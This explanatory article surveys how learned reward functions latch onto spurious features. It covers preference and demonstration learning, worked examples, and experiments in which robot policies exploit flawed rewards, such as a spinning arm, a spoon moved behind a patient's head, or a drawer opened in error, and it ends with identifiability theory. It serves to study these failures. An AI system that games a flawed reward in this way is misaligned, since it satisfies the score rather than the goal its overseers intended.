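# Reward misidentification and spurious features in learned reward functions

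## Learned reward functions and what it means to get one wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that plays a game, steers a robot or writes text) learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. A reward function for a board game is easy to write, such as one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot is harder to put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over the robot's sensors will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Engineers therefore often fit the function to human judgements, which produces a learned reward function, or reward model.

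Those judgements come from a limited set of situations, in which what people care about usually occurs alongside things they do not care about. A reward model can fit the judgements by relying on either. A spurious feature is one that correlates with the intended goal in the training data but is not part of it.

### States, actions and returns

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) sets out the standard description of the setting in full. At each step the world is in some state $s$, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of the boxes in front of it. The agent takes an action $a$, such as a set of motor commands, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. These probabilities are the dynamics. The agent's rule for choosing actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is its policy. The resulting sequence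 of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. Each step earns a reward $r(s, a)$. The return is the sum of these rewards, usually with the reward at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$ so that later steps count for less, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Much of the appeal of learning a reward is that it describes what someone wants done separately from the dynamics of the environment. A correct reward still specifies the same goal when a robot's gripper is replaced, even though a policy learned for the old gripper may be useless with the new one.

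### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent attempting Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and asked which clip was better. Three processes ran in parallel: the agent acted and improved its policy using the current reward model, the program picked pairs of clips from those attempts and sent them to a person, and a training step refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. Each answer took three to five seconds, and the experiments with real people required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

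What connects a reward to an answer is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two trajectories, and $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers $A$. $R(A)$ is the sum of the rewards $r(s,a)$ over the steps of $A$, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.73 when $A$'s total is higher by 1, and 0.98 when it is higher by 4. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

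To fit the reward model, a program computes the probability of each choice that people actually made, multiplies these probabilities together, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the reward (typically the weights of a neural network) to make the product as large as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{(A,B)} P_\theta(A \succ B)$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, the product $\prod$ runs over all pairs in the data, and $A$ is the clip the person chose in each pair. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

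*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that each answer contains at most one bit of information, since it records which clip won but not why.

### Learning from demonstrations

A person who can do the task can also show it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour that it assumes to be good and looks for a reward under which that behaviour is good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, over 100,000 miles of driving, to learn what costs the drivers attached to kinds of road and kinds of turn. Their model gives every possible trajectory a probability:

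$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\theta^\top f(\tau)\right)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\left(\theta^\top f(\tau')\right)$$

For the taxis, $\tau$ is a route and $f(\tau)$ lists its feature totals, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. $\theta$ holds one weight per feature, so $\theta^\top f(\tau)$ is the route's total reward. $Z(\theta)$ sums the exponential of the reward over every possible route $\tau'$, so that the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Worse routes still have some probability, so the model allows for a driver who takes a poor turn. The method is called maximum entropy because, of all the distributions over routes that reproduce the drivers' average feature totals, it uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest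 assumptions beyond those averages.

Fitting raises a feature's weight when the drivers show more of that feature than the model predicts, lowers it when they show less, and stops when the two agree. At that point the learner does as well as the drivers by the true reward, whatever the true weights are, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. This guarantee applies to behaviour on the roads where the drivers drove, and it doesn't show that $\theta$ is right. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering the exact weights an ill-posed problem. For example, if every weight is zero, any demonstration is optimal.

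Gleave and Toyer explain that the formula is exact only when each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, it treats a lucky outcome as something the agent could have chosen. In their example, one path always leads to a reward of 1, while a shortcut leads to the same reward half the time and to −100 the other half, and the formula can still favour the shortcut. A refinement, maximum causal entropy IRL, corrects this by conditioning each action only on what the agent knows when it acts.

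### The red box and the blue box

Hwang and colleagues describe a case small enough to work by hand. A robot should learn to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every training pair shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large red box. Suppose the reward for picking up a box is

$$r = a \cdot \text{size} + b \cdot \text{colour}$$

with size equal to 1 for large and 0 for small, colour equal to 1 for red and 0 for blue, and $a$ and $b$ the weights to learn. The large red box earns $a + b$ and the small blue box earns 0. The Bradley–Terry probability of the annotator's choice is then $1/(1 + \exp(-(a+b)))$, which depends on the sum of the weights and on nothing else. The data fix $a + b$ and leave the split between size and colour completely open:

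| $a$ (size) | $b$ (colour) | Probability of choosing large red over small blue | Probability of choosing large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

All four rows fit the training data equally well, but the last would send the robot after the wrong box. A thousand more pairs of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because each pair multiplies the likelihood of every row by the same number. Something other than the data has to determine which row is learned. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, would select $a = b = 2$, making the choice between a large blue box and a small red one random. If a neural network works from camera images, colour might be easier to extract than size, and the network might learn a reward near the bottom of the table.

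Demonstrations have the same problem here. If the robot can only pick up one box or the other, $Z$ has two terms and the maximum-entropy formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, so the same table applies. Gleave and Toyer suggest that actively asking people for comparisons can avoid the ambiguity that demonstrations leave, though this takes more work from the person. In the box case, a single question about a large blue box and a small red one would show which weight is larger, but someone has to think of asking it.

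Hwang and colleagues set up this problem in a robot simulator with cubes of two sizes. For the task of picking up the larger cube, a plain Bradley–Terry reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the colours stayed as in training, but only 54% when they were swapped. The swap hardly affected accuracy for pushing the larger cube. When the reward model worked from images, however, the swap reduced its accuracy on the pulling task from 100% to about 5%.

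### When a reward counts as misidentified

The usual way to check a reward model is to hold back some of the comparisons, train on the rest, and count how many of the held-out ones the model gets right. If every held-out pair again shows a large red box and a small blue one, the reward in the last row of the table gets them all right, so by this standard there is nothing wrong with it.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give the name reward misidentification to a learned reward that has low test error and yet yields a policy that does badly by the true reward. In their experiments they established it with three checks:

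1. The reward model has low error on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. This rules out the dull explanations, such as too little data or too small a network.
2. A policy trained on the learned reward performs poorly under the true reward.
3. The learned reward gives this poor policy a higher score than it gives a policy trained on the true reward.

Comparing the scores is necessary because reinforcement learning is itself unreliable, and a bad policy may only mean that the search failed. If the learned reward scores the good policy higher, the reward could be fine and the training algorithm may have missed the better behaviour. If it scores the bad policy higher, the search found a policy that the reward favours, so the fault is in the reward. On three simulated robot tasks, Tien and colleagues found all three signs together, with test accuracies above 92%.

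The same checks can be applied to the box reward in a storeroom that holds one large blue box and one small red one. Held-out accuracy was perfect, but the robot fetches the small red box because the learned reward gives it 3 points and gives the large blue box, the correct choice, only 1. If the storeroom also holds a large red box, that box scores 4 and the robot correctly takes it, so the error goes unnoticed. Whether a spurious weight does harm depends on the situations in which the policy works, and a reward can be wrong for a long time before the policy meets a situation where the error matters.

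Two of the checks in the definition require the true reward. Tien and colleagues had it because they worked in simulation and generated the preferences from their own reward function. Outside a simulator, nobody has that function, so people can only watch the policy and judge the result.

### Two failures that look similar

A reward that someone wrote by hand can also be wrong. The true measure of a task is often sparse, say 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which makes it hard to learn from. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how practitioners often replace it with a denser substitute. If the substitute rewards the wrong thing, the error is in a formula that a person wrote and can reread. In the box case, the annotator's answers were all correct, and the error arose in the fitting. The terminology isn't settled, and some robotics papers use "reward misspecification" for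 learned rewards too.

Goal misgeneralization is easier to confuse with misidentification. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was accumulating.

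In both cases the training reward was correct and the policy learned some other goal. This failure differs from a misidentified reward in the score that the training reward gives to the bad behaviour. CoinRun correctly gives no points to an agent that misses the coin, whereas the box reward gives its highest available score to the wrong box. The two failures therefore need different fixes. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, with the reward unchanged. More training on the box reward would only make the robot better at fetching small red boxes. The two failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, when an imperfect objective trains a policy that also generalizes badly.

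### What separates the feature from the goal

A spurious feature does harm once it stops correlating with the goal. The least obvious cause is optimisation itself, which can break the correlation even if nothing in the world changes. Training a policy to score highly moves it into states that no one compared when the reward was learned. For example, Tien and colleagues' simulated feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth to behind the head.

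Other shifts come from changes in the environment. The dynamics may change, as when a bridge closes in Pittsburgh and a cost function fitted only to drivers' usual routes must now rank detours. Objects and scenes also change constantly. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a person demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop. The person means to keep liquids away from electronics, but the robot learns to avoid laptops.

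Even a different camera position can change a learned reward. Many recent reward models for robots build on vision-language models, which are trained on images or video together with text and can score how well a picture fits an instruction. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took images of five simulated tasks from three viewpoints and examined the lists of numbers such a model uses to represent them. The images grouped by viewpoint rather than by task, so a reward computed from those numbers changes when the camera moves. The last kind of shift is in embodiment, the physical form of the demonstrator or robot. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as reward models on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. None did well across the full set, but tasks and cameras varied along with the robots, so the result cannot be attributed to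 the robots' bodies alone.

### Five views of the remedy

Researchers who stress that the data fit many possible rewards want to observe behaviour toward the same goal under several different dynamics, since fewer wrong rewards can explain all of it. Researchers working on reward distances propose comparing a learned reward directly with a reference reward, without training a policy on either. Advocates of invariance want a reward whose relation to human judgement stays the same in every environment. For a chatbot, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), this means a score that does not respond to features such as the length of the answer. Hwang and colleagues propose asking people to give reasons for their choices, which adds information that the comparisons lack. Lee and colleagues rely on varied data. They trained their reward models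 on 45,000 scored episodes from many robots and tasks, where a cue that happens to work in one laboratory is less likely to work in all the others.

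## Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Before 2022, the evidence that rewards learned from preferences go wrong was mostly anecdotal and came from Atari games, robot navigation and language-model training. Tien and colleagues ran the first systematic study, in simulators where the true reward was known.

### Three tasks and their results

Reacher is a robot arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. The true reward for Reacher is short:

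$$r = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes distance from the target and the second penalizes motor effort. The other two tasks add terms for things like food eaten, food spilled, scratching and force on the patient.

Tien and colleagues generated their preference data without human participants. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made the robot take a random action at each step with probability $\epsilon$, which ranged from 0 (all expert actions) to 1 (all random actions). They took 324 of the resulting episodes, formed every possible pair, and labelled the episode with the higher true return as the preferred one, which gave 52,326 comparisons. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, learned a reward from these comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to train one policy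 on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. They averaged the results over three random seeds and measured test accuracy on 1,770 pairs of new episodes.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
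| Learned reward's score for the learned-reward policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows rule out failed policy optimization as the explanation, because in every task the learned reward scores the worse-performing policy higher.

Increasing the dataset from 780 comparisons to 52,326 of the same kind only raised success from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher and from zero to 0.013 in Itch Scratching. Tien and colleagues describe the failure as independent of dataset size, which is fair for those two tasks but too strong for Feeding, where success rose from 0.057 to 0.603.

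They also report a task in which more data fixed the learned reward. HalfCheetah is a simulated running animal whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. The learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score when trained on 780 comparisons, but with 52,326 it gave 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and 191 to the policy trained on the learned reward. The latter policy still ran badly, this time because of the reinforcement learning rather than the reward. So the three failures don't generalize to every task, and a reward that depends almost entirely on one input seems to be about the easiest case.

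### How each reward went wrong

The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins, even though the same learned reward correctly ranks an ordinary folded arm below one that reaches the target. The difference is speed. In the training episodes, high angular velocity was weakly correlated with high reward, so the network learned a small positive weight on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight is 0.01 and velocities in the training data stay below 5. Velocity then adds at most 0.05 to the reward at each step, which is too little to change the order of most pairs, so test accuracy hardly suffers. But a policy that spins at 500, far outside the training range, gets 5 per step from velocity alone, which can exceed anything it could get by reaching the target.

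Feeding failed through a missing absolute value. Let $d$ be the position of the spoon along the line of approach, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true reward contains $-|d|$, and the network learned something close to $-d$. While the spoon is in front of the face, the two are the same function:

| Spoon position | $d$ | $-\lvert d\rvert$ | $-d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | 20 | −20 | −20 |
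| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm past the mouth | −20 | −20 | +20 |

The learned reward correctly scored feeding the patient above spilling the food, but it scored moving the spoon behind the patient's head above both. In most training episodes, the spoon approached from the front, so few comparisons were relevant to the last row.

In Itch Scratching, the policy turns the last section of the arm in circles while keeping its tip near the itch. The network had put too much weight on the commands to two of the arm's joints and had made the same signed-distance error as in Feeding. Another difficulty is that a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved more than a set distance since the last contact, and presses no harder than a set force. The network's inputs included all the necessary measurements. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger networks and perfect labels,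 and removed the irrelevant inputs, but the policy still did not learn to scratch. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input called "scratched", which indicates whether a scratch has just happened.

They suspect that each measurement matters only in combination with the others, while a cue such as a joint command correlates with reward throughout the episode and is easier to fit. The fix works, but it requires an engineer who already knows which concept the network has missed and can write a detector for it.

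### Inputs, network size and labels

Tien and colleagues next varied the conditions one at a time, beginning with distractor features, which are inputs that play no part in the true reward. Five of Reacher's thirteen inputs affect the true reward: three coordinates of the gap between fingertip and target, and two motor torques. The other eight describe joint angles, joint velocities and the target's location. Removing all eight improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers restored more of them.

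Deleting irrelevant inputs in the same way did not help in Feeding. The misleading input there was the distance between spoon and mouth, which belongs in the true reward. The network had learned the wrong relationship between that distance and the reward, which deleting other inputs can't correct, and deleting the distance would remove the input the reward most needs. Knowing which features are relevant is therefore not enough to determine the reward. The reward model must also learn how each feature affects the reward in regions the data hardly cover.

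Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, deliberately planted distractors in a benchmark of six small grid-world tasks. In one task, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In episodes where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water is as good a sign of success as arrival, though the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. Standard preference learning gave very uneven results across five seeds. In a version with lava to cross, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues found that the deciding factor was how often the learned reward matched the spurious goal. An average can hide this because some runs succeed and others fail completely, which is a reason to be careful with the three-seed results in the table above.

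Larger networks did not reliably help. Only Feeding with the full 52,326 comparisons improved steadily as the network grew. In Reacher, performance rose at first and then dropped below that of the smallest network. On the small datasets, larger networks did worse, as ordinary overfitting would predict. A larger network can match the true reward more closely on the training episodes but less closely elsewhere. The researchers checked this in one case using EPIC, a distance between reward functions, and the results were consistent with it.

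To study errors in the labels, Tien and colleagues replaced each episode's total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \delta^{\,H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $H$ is the last step. A large $\beta$ makes the simulated annotator choose the better episode almost every time, and a small one makes the choice closer to a coin toss. When $\delta$ is below 1, early events count for less than late ones. They tested four imperfect annotators against a perfect one:

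- *Stochastic*: $\beta = 1$, so close pairs often get the wrong label.
- *Myopic*: $\delta = 0.99$, so that a reward 100 steps before the end counts for about 37% of one at the end.
- *Skip*: the annotator declines to compare two episodes that are both poor.
- *Mistakes*: one label in ten is flipped at random.

Reward models trained on imperfect labels still had high test accuracy, but the resulting policies performed much worse. The stochastic and skipping annotators produced reward models at least as accurate as the perfect annotator's. Fewer than 3% of the stochastic annotator's labels were wrong. Enlarging the dataset at the same error rate seemed to make the policy worse, and noise combined with distractors did more damage than either alone. The skipping annotator is perhaps the more telling case, since every label it gives is correct. Its labels don't show which failures are worse than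 others, and a policy in training produces many failures.

Reward models for text show a similar insensitivity. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, after randomly swapping a share of the labels. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a loss that few quality checks would detect. The margin, the average gap in score between the preferred and the rejected answer, shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. It halved at 16% swapped labels for one model and at 33% for another. These measurements cover only the reward models, so they are evidence about how well accuracy reveals bad labels, but not about how a chatbot trained on such a reward would behave.

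The most severe effect came from hiding information. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that describe the food in the Feeding task, success fell from 0.973 to 0.040, as the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The fully informed model's 0.973 is much higher than the 0.603 in the main table, so it is safest to compare numbers only within an experiment. A policy trained on the true reward without the food inputs succeeded 99% of the time, which shows that the robot could do the task without observing the food. The reward model couldn't learn the task without those inputs because the labels depended on information it didn't have. It compensated by putting too much weight on the spoon's distance and on joint movements that have no bearing on the reward.

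### Looking inside a learned reward

The explanations above rest largely on saliency maps, which show the gradient $\partial r / \partial x_i$ for each input $x_i$ at each time step, or how fast the reward changes with that input. In Feeding, the gradient for spoon position should switch sign as the spoon passes the mouth, but the map showed it nearly constant. Tien and colleagues paired each saliency map with a second map showing how far each input ranges during an episode. Finding the fault in Reacher takes both maps, because the gradient is small but the range of velocities is enormous.

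The method comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* by Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), who believed theirs was the first work to apply neural-network interpretability tools to reward functions. They trained their networks directly on the true reward values, which is easier than learning from comparisons. In one experiment, an agent moves through a grid towards a goal square and earns 1 for covering it. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the picture after the move, although the true reward also depends on the picture before the move, which shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal square was visible and 1 if none was. They tested this with pictures that could not occur in the game. With the goal erased, the learned reward was close to 1. With two goals on the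 grid and the agent standing on one, it was close to 0, and with many goals it turned negative.

The reward model for the Atari game Seaquest learned a similar shortcut. It depended mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, so it is useless for prediction, and the model relied on the ball instead.

A reward model that has learned a wrong rule doesn't always produce a bad policy. When Michaud and colleagues placed two goals in the grid world, the learned reward's outputs were very inaccurate, but a policy trained on it did about as well as one trained on the true reward. When they removed the score from Seaquest, the learned reward became very noisy but still trained a policy that earned 540 points, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. To make the grid-world reward fail, they had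 to imagine a new object that deletes all goals when touched, which the agent would then seek out. Saliency maps identify what a reward responds to, but they don't show whether the resulting policy will be good, because some large changes in a reward, such as doubling every value, don't affect behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change it completely.

Two later projects address parts of this problem. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert the learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one before plotting it, which often makes the plot much easier to read. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of many. It finds a separable pattern that marks unstable judgements, and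 the same features allow a correction without retraining.

Tien and colleagues also measured how far the trained policy had moved from the data. They collected 50 episodes from the reward's training set and 50 from the policy, and trained a classifier to tell which source a given state and action $x$ came from. Let $\ell(x)$ be the classifier's log-odds that $x$ came from the policy. If the classifier is a good one, then

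$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training data}}[\ell(x)]$$

estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sources, summed over both directions. It is zero when nothing distinguishes them. Hiding the food in the Feeding task raised $D$ from 4.7 to 45.7, and stochastic labels raised it from 4.7 to 13.2. In Itch Scratching, removing distractors cut it from 18.7 to 8.6.

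$D$ is useful for detecting gross failures but unreliable for smaller ones. Removing distractors from Feeding raised $D$ slightly, and noisy labels lowered it slightly in Reacher with the large dataset. Exceptions are also likely in principle, because a policy that does something new and good also leaves the training data. Subtracting a multiple of $D$ from the reward is not a sufficient fix, and it made performance worse in their trial.

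### Human labels and larger reward models

The study's labels came from a formula, its networks were tiny by current standards, and its inputs were short lists of measurements instead of camera images. Any of these simplifications could have exaggerated the problem or hidden part of it. Work from 2026 relaxes all three.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, used human labels. Their robot uses the reward model to plan, not to train a policy. At every step, it takes the plan from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, generates 256 random variations, scores them with the reward model, and acts on a weighted average. A temperature setting controls how strongly the top-scoring plans dominate the average. The planner predicted outcomes with the true simulator, so failures could not be due to wrong forecasts.

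For a drawer-opening task, one of the two authors labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true returns. When the author expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the resulting reward model had a held-out accuracy of 0.97, the highest of any they trained. The imitating policy alone opened the drawer in 10 out of 10 runs. Gentle search on the human-label reward opened it in 20 out of 20 runs, but hard search opened it in 0 out of 20, because the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Hard search on the true reward opened the drawer every time.

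The cause seems to be 55 pairs that the labeller marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose ranked the episodes in each of the 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even though every remaining label was correct. A planner choosing among small variations of one plan needs a reward model that ranks nearly equal episodes correctly, and people find those episodes hard to compare. This fits the result for the skipping annotator, that missing comparisons can do as much harm as wrong ones.

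On a window-opening task, however, search with the learned reward helped at every number of labels. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search stopped being harmful on the drawer task, but it still cut the return from 977 to 319 on a plate-sliding task. The experiments all used simulations and small networks, and only two people provided the labels for the arm.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained from human and scripted preferences and reports a milder effect. Over seven datasets, the average score was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones. Most tasks hardly changed, and the largest drop, on a walking task, was from 108 to 91. These policies learned from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, so they probably had less opportunity to find states that nobody had labelled. The damage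 from human labels therefore depends on how hard training optimizes the policy against the learned reward, and over which states.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested large reward models that score camera images against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already ajar. Fine-tuning a 252-million-parameter policy on scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's completion signal instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points, an increase within the margin of error.

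This failure is harder to notice than the spinning arm, because the success rate improved. But Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 for the policy trained on Robometer and by only 0.062 for the policy trained on the completion signal, so the reward again favoured the worse policy.

Robometer looked accurate before training, because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved little, and such attempts are easy to score low. A success outscored an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts together. Training makes an outcome more frequent when it scores above the outcomes it can replace, so successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common, even though wrong-drawer attempts scored slightly lower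 than successes on average.

Luo and colleagues confirmed the cause by resetting every object that the instruction did not name after each attempt, rendering the images again, and having Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer openings then rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1. Rendering the images again without the reset did not fix the problem. RoboReward-8B, another large reward model, also raised both success and wrong-drawer openings. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8% of trials to 24% after training on Robometer and to 10% after training on the completion signal.

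Whether the flaw caused harm still depended on the scene. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a decoy stood nearby. In two arrangements of the cubes, training on Robometer eliminated stacking of the decoy. In a third, it raised the rate of decoy stacking from 20% to 69%, because Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two starting positions, and the decoy started there in that arrangement.

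## The view that the data leave the reward undetermined

In the box example, four different rewards fit the training answers equally well. Some researchers regard this as the core of the problem. They ask which rewards would still fit if the data were unlimited and the fitting perfect. If several would, and they lead to different behaviour once the environment changes, a larger dataset or a better training algorithm gives no reason to expect the learner to find the right one. The engineer has to change what the learner observes or rule out some rewards in advance.

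The case is strongest for learning from demonstrations, because there the mathematics gives the exact set of rewards that fit.

### Potential shaping

The central result comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

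$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the dynamics. To see why, add up the discounted extra terms along a trajectory of $n$ steps:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to its two end terms. As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n$ goes to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so the return of every policy shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make the resulting policy suboptimal unless one knows more about the environment.

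Engineers sometimes add shaping because rewarding progress towards a goal can speed up learning, but it causes trouble for someone trying to infer a reward. Shaping is harmless under new dynamics only if the extra term uses the state $s'$ that the agent reaches. Many learned rewards take only the state $s$ and action $a$ as inputs, so they can only reflect where the action led during training.

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot stands at a junction. The left corridor leads to its charger and the right one to a cupboard, and the episode ends after either. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 10 at the charger and 0 elsewhere, shaping turns the true reward into this one:

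| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left at the junction | 0 | 9 |
| Turning right at the junction | 0 | 0 |
| Being at the charger | 10 | 0 |
| Being at the cupboard | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 0, so a robot behaves the same whichever it follows. If the charger is moved to the right-hand corridor and the cupboard to the left, the true reward sends the robot right, while the shaped one still gives 9 for turning left. Turning left is a spurious feature, like the colour of the box. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument for deterministic environments in general.

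### What one expert reveals

An ordinary optimal policy shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. Most of the theory therefore assumes entropy regularization, as maximum causal entropy IRL does. The expert receives a bonus for randomness, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action choices, in addition to the reward. Such an expert sometimes takes worse actions, but less often the worse they are.

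Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$, bonus included, and $Q(s,a)$ the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\right)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

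Demonstrations show the expert's policy $\pi$ but not the value function $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved that replacing $V$ with any function $v$ gives a reward for which the expert's policy is optimal. Two such rewards, built from $v$ and $v'$, differ exactly by shaping with $\Phi = v' - v$. This leaves one free number per state, so in an environment with 1,000 states and five actions, where the reward consists of 5,000 numbers, a perfect record of the expert's policy leaves a 1,000-dimensional family of candidates.

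Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares the changes to a reward that cannot be detected from a data source with the changes that do not matter for a given use. The ambiguity is harmless if none of the undetectable changes matter for that use. This is true of training a new policy in the expert's own environment, because shaping does not affect this use.

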